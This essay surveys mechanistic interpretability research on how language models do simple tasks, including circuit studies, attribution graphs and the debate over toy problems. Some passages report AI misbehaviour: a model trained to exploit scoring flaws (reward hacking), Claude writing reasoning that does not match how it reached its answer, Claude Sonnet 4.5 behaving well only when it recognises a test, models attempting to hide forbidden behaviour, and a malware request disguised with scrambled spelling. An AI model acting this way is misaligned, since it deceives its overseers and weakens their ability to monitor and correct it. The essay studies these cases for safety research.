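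A rule such as "active when the result is between 150 and 180" describes when a neuron responds, but a full explanation would also show how the earlier layers combine 226 and 68 so that it can respond. The study also covers nothing above 1,000 in Llama3-8B, because the numbers and results had to be single tokens.

### Multiple choice in a model with 70 billion weights

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply these methods to a very large model. The researchers studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four lettered options. The task needed a large model, since the 70-billion-weight version chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time and the 7-billion version 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers scored the text of the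 answers instead of the letters, the smaller model reached 32 per cent, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter.

The Chinchilla study simplified the multiple-choice task in two ways. It used six topics on which the model did particularly well, and it examined only how the model finds the letter of the right answer after identifying that answer. It left the question of how the model identifies the answer for later work.

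Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one directly raises the right letter's score compared with the other three. 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, supplied 80 per cent of the total increase. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter, the model gave that letter most of the time.

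The main route has two stages. First, heads called content gatherers move information from the text of the right answer to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it. These heads resemble the name movers in IOI.

Lieberum and colleagues studied how the correct letter heads select a letter by compressing the vectors that determine their attention to three dimensions, which caused no loss of performance. These dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". The heads also seem to depend on something specific to the letters A to D. When random letters replaced these, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of what it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads hardly contributed.

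The 13 MLP blocks remain mostly unexplained. Most of them strongly favoured one or two letters, and Lieberum and colleagues did not examine the neurons inside them. The study showed that the methods can run on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but it explains only the part of the task most like IOI.

### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing features instead of whole heads and blocks, with a separate graph for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

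1. **Train replacement features.** A second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to imitate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
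2. **Label the features.** Researchers look at passages of text in which a feature is active. If these are mostly about Texas, they label it "Texas".
3. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP block's output. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt.
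4. **Calculate the connections.** For each pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one.
5. **Simplify the graph.** A program removes features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth and still accounts for 80 per cent of the behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.
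6. **Test the result.** They strengthen or weaken groups of features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, step 4 needs only multiplication:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 2 to it. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.4, the "Texas" feature's total input is 3.0, and the error term's share, about 13 per cent, is unexplained.

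The error terms make a substantial difference. Without them, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, which outside researchers can run themselves. Neuronpedia lists versions for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion weights.

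### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that raise the scores of capital cities in general, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features.

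The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaken "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Weaken "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Weaken "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
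| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This last test is the most convincing, because a model that relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". The tests that measure effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method used to change features forces some of the effects in earlier layers to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the answer itself. The experiments show that the intermediate step affects the answer, but not how much it contributes compared with the direct route.

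Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to study arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found rough rules like those Nikankin and colleagues had described, and could also see how some of the rules feed others. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, both feed a feature that favours answers ending in 5. At the same time, other features estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suggest the name "graph of heuristics" because the rules build on one another.

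### How often the graphs help, and what they omit

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the simple diagrams in the paper depend on a researcher's judgement about what to group and leave out.

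The graphs' largest omission is how attention patterns form. They take the patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an induction head attended to "Sally" because it followed the previous "Aunt". The same omission would hide most of the IOI circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

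It also hides the important step in answering multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature active after "(B)", but doesn't show why the model prefers that option. Ameisen and colleagues needed a separate investigation to find features that mark the correct answer.

Franco and colleagues instead traced the Dallas prompt through attention in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. In their trace, attention heads link "state" to "containing" and then "containing" to "Dallas". But the signals between heads were harder to label than in smaller models. On IOI prompts, 31 per cent of the signals had a label that fitted better than chance, about half the share in GPT-2 small.

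Another gap is that the graph can't show where error terms come from. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, so researchers again need a counterfactual.

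The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues had only examples of ordinary text to go on, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of small numbers. Features may also be too narrow. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

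Finally, the replacement can reach the right output by a different route from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The paper gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This matters particularly for two-step facts, because the distortion could create a shortcut such as a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph alone can't show whether that shortcut exists in Claude.

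### A simple task for a complex behaviour

Anthropic later began to trace why attention heads attend where they do, and applied this work to a behaviour that matters for safety. Its *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes what happens when a user states a harmful purpose before asking Claude 3.5 Haiku a factual question. Claude answered all 129 two-option questions correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1 per cent when a statement of harmful intent came first.

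That is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If Claude reliably identified the right answer and then chose the other one, its accuracy should have fallen towards zero. The researchers tested three possible explanations:

- **Claude no longer represents the right answer as correct.** The evidence was mostly against this. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option for 93 per cent of the questions.
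- **The heads still select the right answer, and a later component reverses it.** This was wrong, because the heads that normally select the right answer often attended to the wrong option.
- **Something interferes with those heads.** The evidence supported this explanation.

Attention depends on how well features at the current position match features at earlier positions. Normally, a feature for needing an answer matches the "correct answer" feature, so the heads attend to the correct option. After a statement of harmful intent, another feature also becomes active at the current position. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because in other text it appears where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. This feature lowers attention to positions with "harm detection" features. Its effect on attention was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs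 of features. The two options therefore get similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often gets slightly more.

Weakening this one feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Weakening only its effect on some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The explanation is still incomplete. If harm detection draws attention away from the right option, weakening it on that option should also restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that harm detection may involve many features across many layers. They also found that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they couldn't describe. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements.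 The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Although the behaviour is complex, the task meets the usual conditions for circuit research. For example, the answer is one letter, and each question without its harmful statement serves as a counterfactual. In a real conversation, a user who states a harmful purpose would more often get a written reply, which would be much harder to explain.

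### Making models easier to trace

Another way to study harder tasks is to change the model so that its circuits are smaller. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with an ordinary trained model and train it further to use as little attention as possible. They add a switch to every link between two token positions in every head:

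probability that the link is on = σ(query × key)

Here the query and key are the vectors that already determine attention. Multiplying them gives one number, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the expected number of links that are on while keeping the model's prediction error at or below a chosen limit.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
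| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Chosen limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

In GPT-2 small, this leaves an average head with fewer than ten links in a passage of 64 tokens. Draye and colleagues could reproduce 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer with up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections than in the original model. In the attribution graphs they built for the sparse models, each connection between features involved fewer heads, so the heads responsible were easier to identify. This helps address the main omission in Anthropic's graphs.

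The method works on a 7-billion-weight model, but that doesn't yet show it works on hard tasks. One of the method's main examples is copying the next letter of a repeated sequence, which induction heads are already known to do. The method also leaves the MLP blocks as dense as before, and those blocks perform most of the computation in arithmetic. A circuit in the altered model may also differ from the one in the original.

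In other work from 2025, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers from scratch, forcing most of the weights to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then found small circuits for simple tasks they had designed themselves, such as closing a quotation mark in Python code. Models with fewer active weights are less capable, which makes it difficult to use this approach on tasks that only strong models can do.

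Other researchers use the model's own neurons as the units of a circuit, so they don't have to train a replacement model, which would introduce errors. Arora and colleagues have traced circuits of neurons for several tasks, including naming the capital of the state that a given city is in.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how far neurons can be understood in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron therefore seems to matter mainly when its activation is extreme.

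They then had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Most neurons had one main role, though some had several. One neuron that usually responds to Colorado also had a rare role involving tornadoes.

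These results describe individual parts of the model. They don't show how thousands of neurons combine to solve a problem. The neurons that matter also change from one prompt to the next, so describing the circuit for one prompt may explain little about how the model does the task in general.

### Text longer than one token

Researchers have explained far less about generated text. The best-known study, by Lindsey and colleagues, is about rhyming. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

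Claude planned the rhyme before it began the second line, rather than looking for one after writing most of the line. In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also tested the prediction of the last word. Adding a feature for "green" and suppressing the features for both rhymes changed that prediction only when they did so at the line break. The planned word also influenced some of the words leading up to it.

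This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement may have lacked the right features.

Free text also needs a different measure of success. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers, such as a preference for answers that encourage people to vote. After an ordinary answer about law schools, the model would add unrelated advice. They sampled 50 continuations from that point, of which about 42 per cent mentioned calling the emergency number 9-1-1 and 56 per cent encouraged voting. After they weakened the features for the scoring flaws, the figures fell to 6 and 0 per cent. Counting the topics of many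 samples gave a clear measure only because the strange advice was easy to recognise.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also examines written reasoning. In one example, Claude already had a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps therefore did not show how Claude had reached the answer.

Each graph in these cases explains one token. For the law school answer, for example, Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the first word of the unrelated advice, but did not trace how the model chose all the other words. The studies of boxes, arithmetic and multiple choice also explain only a single token. None of these studies has traced a long answer from its first token to its last, or followed a written chain of reasoning through every step that affects the conclusion. Nor has any fully explained how a model settles on the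 right answer to an exam question before it selects the letter. Keller and Eisenmann's more general overview in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that current methods are far from explaining everything these models do.

Making more graphs would not solve the problem by itself. An answer of 200 tokens would need 200 graphs, each with hundreds of features even after pruning, and researchers would still have to work out how the graphs fit together. If the model gave a different answer to the same prompt, they would have to redo most of that work.

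## Whether findings from simple tasks carry over

Finally, the case for simple tasks assumes that what researchers learn from them holds elsewhere. Wang and colleagues presented their circuit as evidence that people can understand large models mechanistically, and hoped it would lead to work on larger models and harder tasks.

Researchers often compare studying simple tasks to biology and call the small networks they use "model organisms". Geneticists learned about inheritance from fruit flies, which are cheap to keep and breed quickly, and much of what they learned was also true of other animals. Flies and humans have common ancestors, which gives a reason to expect a finding in one to hold in the other, but two language models usually have no common ancestor. They resemble each other because they are transformers trained to predict similar text, and only experiments can show whether that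 is enough for findings to carry over.

Methods, components such as induction heads, and whole mechanisms such as the one proposed for IOI may also differ in whether they carry over from simple tasks.

### Whether the methods carry over

Methods developed on simple tasks can run on much larger models, as the Chinchilla study showed, but they don't always work as well there, even on the same task. Path patching, for example, recovered much less of IOI in Qwen2.5-7B than in GPT-2 small.

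A method can also score well on its developers' measure but prove disappointing in practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how this happened to Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them mainly by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct a model's activations. The method worked on frontier models, and some designs improved the scores, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

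The team learned more from trying to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built on them would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model.

### Parts that recur

There is better evidence that findings about individual parts carry over. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported them in models with up to 13 billion weights. In GPT-2 small, two induction heads help with both IOI and greater-than.

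In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested whether a model uses the same components for different tasks. They first found that the IOI circuit reappears in GPT-2 medium. They then gave that model a second task, in which a prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

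Merullo and colleagues also used what they knew about IOI to improve the model's performance on the colour task. GPT-2 medium got 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. In IOI, certain heads suppress the wrong name, but in the colour task the corresponding heads did little to suppress the wrong colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence that findings carry over than the overlap between the two circuits, because Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks can also share many components. But choosing a colour from a list is close to choosing a name from a sentence, so the result gives little evidence about whether findings carry over to tasks that need more than copying.

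*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The types of head needed for these tasks appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Sometimes a head stopped performing a function and another began performing it, but the general algorithm stayed the same. So a list of heads such as "9.6, 9.9 and 10.0" may describe only one model at one point in training, while a description of what those heads do can stay accurate for longer.

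### IOI in models with up to 32 billion weights

If models can implement the same algorithm with different heads, comparing heads is a poor way to tell whether two models work alike. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, instead looks for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for performing a task and has a counterpart in other models.

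Schiffman first tested the idea on three tiny transformers trained from different random starting weights. Each learned to predict a sequence of four symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Their final weights had almost nothing in common. Each network's activations had 64 dimensions, but only three were needed for the task, and these pointed in almost unrelated directions from one network to the next. After a change of coordinates, however, the values in these dimensions matched across the networks with a correlation of about 0.99, so the networks had learned the same computation but stored it differently.

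The method, algorithmic core extraction, has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and record its activations at one layer and one token position. Subtract the average.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the model's preference between two answers.
3. Find the directions that both vary between prompts and affect the answer.
4. Test them by keeping only those directions, removing them, or reversing the model's position along them.

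The third step works roughly like this:

importance of a direction ≈ how much it varies × how strongly the answer responds to it

Suppose one direction varies by 5 units but has no effect on the answer. A second varies by only 0.01 but changes the answer by 2 per unit. A third varies by 2 and changes the answer by 1.5 per unit. Multiplying variation by effect gives scores of 0, 0.02 and 3, so only the third belongs in the core.

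Schiffman applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The prompts came in pairs that differed only in which name was repeated. The score is 1 if the model's outputs always separate the two kinds of prompt correctly, 0.5 if they do no better than chance, and 0 if they always reverse the two.

The first attempt looked only at the last token. In every model, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to produce the right answer, and reversing it made the model choose the wrong name. But removing the core did little damage, so the model could use something outside it instead.

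Schiffman then extracted one core at the repeated name, between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, and another at the last token, between 72 and 88 per cent of the way through. The test sentences used wordings and names that Schiffman had not used to find the cores.

| Change | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core alone | Below 0.07 |
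| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Together, the two cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions, which was at most 4.8 per cent of the size of the model's activations.

The cores also seem to be connected in a similar way in different models. Schiffman fitted a linear formula that predicts the second core's state from the first's, then replaced the first core's value with its value from the other prompt in a pair. On average, a model's own formula predicted 77 per cent of the resulting change in the second core. A formula from another model predicted 60 per cent when translated into the new model's coordinates, and none when Schiffman scrambled the translation.

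This is the best evidence so far that an account of IOI carries over from GPT-2 small to much larger models. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small detects the repetition at the position of the first core and selects the name at the position of the second. The second core is less informative, because the last token's activations have to contain the answer in some form by the late layers.

The match is still coarse. A core shows where the information is and how to change it, but not which heads or MLP blocks produce it. Removing both cores also left some models well above chance, at up to 0.69. Schiffman calls necessity, sufficiency and control "an incomplete vocabulary" for describing a mechanism, and says the method requires a precise question to start from. The researcher must already know which two answers to compare.

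The models could do IOI with fewer dimensions than an experimenter had to remove to stop them. Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough to perform the task and to reverse the answer. Schiffman found a similar gap in small networks trained on modular addition. As training continued, their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions because the networks stored more equivalent versions of the same calculation, but the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed. Schiffman suggests the same process may explain the gap in IOI. The backup heads in GPT-2 small may be another sign of this redundancy.

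### From one verb to a whole passage

All of these comparisons use IOI prompts. Schiffman studied subject–verb agreement and tested whether a finding from one-token answers holds in longer text.

In each of the six models, a single direction largely determined whether the model preferred "is" and "was" or "are" and "were". After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the model's position along this direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Each model's position along its own direction also correlated with the other models' positions, at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

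Schiffman then altered the same direction at every step while the models wrote freely, and all six began to make agreement errors. GPT-2 medium, for instance, continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". The errors also spread to words other than the four verbs used to find the direction, such as "has" and "have". So the models also use the direction found with the simple task in ordinary writing. Grammatical number may be an unusually easy case, though, because it has only two values and comes up in almost every sentence.

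### Explanations that fail on new inputs

A simplified version of a model can closely match the original on familiar prompts but mispredict its behaviour on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on transformers trained for controlled tasks, including matching nested brackets and completing code. The researchers simplified each model's internal representations, for example by keeping only their main dimensions, and compared the simplified version with the original.

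The original model and its simplified version agreed more closely on inputs like those in training than on inputs that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better, so an explanation based on it would have overstated the original model's reliability.

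The prompts that repeat both names showed that the procedure proposed for IOI has the same weakness. Schiffman's tests with new names and sentences rule out a dependence on particular wording, but those sentences still have the form of IOI. An explanation of a model is most useful in situations nobody has tested, and a good score on the original task gives little assurance that the explanation holds there.

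### The case against toy problems

Some researchers think this reliance on simple tasks has held the field back. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They wanted researchers to test their tools on practical jobs such as finding and repairing faults in a model and resisting attacks. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, developed the criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023).

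Casper objects to how the examples are chosen as well as to their small size. Explaining a network requires a hypothesis about the algorithm it uses, and on real problems, thinking of one may be the hardest step. Researchers largely avoid that step when they choose a task because a short procedure solves it. Confirming such an easy hypothesis shows little about whether the approach would work where none is available. Choosing tasks by hand also makes it easy to publish only the cases that worked.

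Much of the evidence on simple tasks supports the criticism that findings from them may not carry over. Most of what people use language models for doesn't meet the conditions that make a task traceable. Even for a simple task like indirect object identification (IOI), the published circuit omits effects that researchers would have no reason to look for if they started from the short procedure for solving the task.

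Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) that small models are quick to study and that findings from them often hold in larger ones, with induction heads as the main example. This is a good answer to the claim that small models teach nothing, but it doesn't address Casper's point about hypotheses, because induction is a simple procedure that researchers could recognise once they saw it.

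Nanda has since become much less optimistic about what the work can achieve. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the most ambitious version of the field, which Nanda once hoped for, is "probably dead", and Nanda sees no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Casper and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and several universities. *Open Problems* describes understanding a network's mechanisms as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals, and says the methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before many of the benefits can follow. Judged by those goals, a faithful circuit for IOI is not enough by itself, but that doesn't settle whether simple tasks were a good starting point.

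### What the laboratories have done

In December 2025, Nanda and the rest of the Google DeepMind team announced that they had stopped trying to fully explain how neural networks work. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, an approach they call "pragmatic interpretability". They say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the field has produced its useful results so far with a very incomplete understanding.

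Their main example is an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found one direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a circuit explaining how the model recognises tests to do this.

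Nanda and colleagues now want each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test of progress towards a real goal. A proxy task can be as narrow as IOI, but researchers choose it because success on it should make them believe they are closer to the goal. By this standard, finding the IOI circuit more accurately is worthwhile only if doing so predicts success at something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

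Nanda and colleagues do not say that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that the team's strategy steers people away from important discoveries, because nobody can predict what a breakthrough will be good for. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This objection supports curiosity-driven research in general, which the team still allows, provided researchers eventually test their findings on a proxy task.

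Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction.

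Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only a model's output may therefore miss more problems, which makes it more urgent to monitor its activations directly. Claude and other systems have also carried out harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden behaviour, and investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did.

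The two teams that did much of the best-known work on circuits no longer treat a complete mechanical account of a model as their main goal, so fewer people are now working to extend the results from simple tasks into such an account. The teams changed course for reasons of usefulness and urgency, not because they had found the circuits for simple tasks to be wrong. They still use partial understanding of a model as one of their tools.

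### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Researchers at Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) that people can understand most neurons in modern networks directly, even in models with trillions of weights. If so, researchers would have less need to practise on small models first.

The argument is partly about a lesson the field drew from InceptionV1, an early model organism. Cammarata and others studied this image-recognition network closely. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and most neurons in its last layer seemed to have no single meaning. Researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with overlapping combinations of neurons. Many concluded that they had to untangle a network with sparse autoencoders or similar methods before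 they could study it.

Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, and that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The original illustration of superposition was a single circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, says no later part of the network uses that combination, and knows of no second published example. InceptionV1's last layer was messy mainly because of flaws in the network's design. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

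If Cammarata is right, the field generalised for years from a peculiarity of one network. That would be a reason for caution about relying on model organisms, though Cammarata proposes studying more networks in the same detail. Among versions of the image network that differed 300-fold in size, the small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. A part found in a small network may therefore correspond to many narrower parts in a large one.

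For language models, the essay gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for some of this difference, and different standards may too. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

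### How other researchers responded

The essay attracted both excitement and criticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes the essay's conclusion. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

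Hilton and Cammarata can both be partly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model reaches an answer. In the greater-than circuit, for example, researchers know what the main neurons do but not how those neurons use the start year. A list of what each neuron responds to would explain even less about how a model does the IOI task, which depends heavily on where attention heads attend.

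A more specific challenge came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire's follow-up study had found that one model's predictions got only slightly worse without most of its neuron activations. That model is a mixture of experts, so it runs only a few of its many MLP sub-blocks on each token. The study also removed no activations from one sub-block that is always active. For 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same rise in error.

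In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which suggests that neurons become more specialised. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Whether it counts as simpler depends on the purpose, and for someone trying to trace one answer, the number matters more than the share. The test measures only how many neurons are needed, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that each has an understandable job.

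*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) supports part of the essay's conclusion with a different argument. Linsefors argues that if neurons shared concepts in this way everywhere, interference would create too much noise. But Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. Attention heads take their input from that stream, so clean neurons would not by themselves make the signals between heads easy to interpret.

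Whether findings carry over may also depend on the text researchers use to test their explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that some of Goodfire's findings probably transfer to commercial models, but notes that a main purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text but incomplete in those situations.
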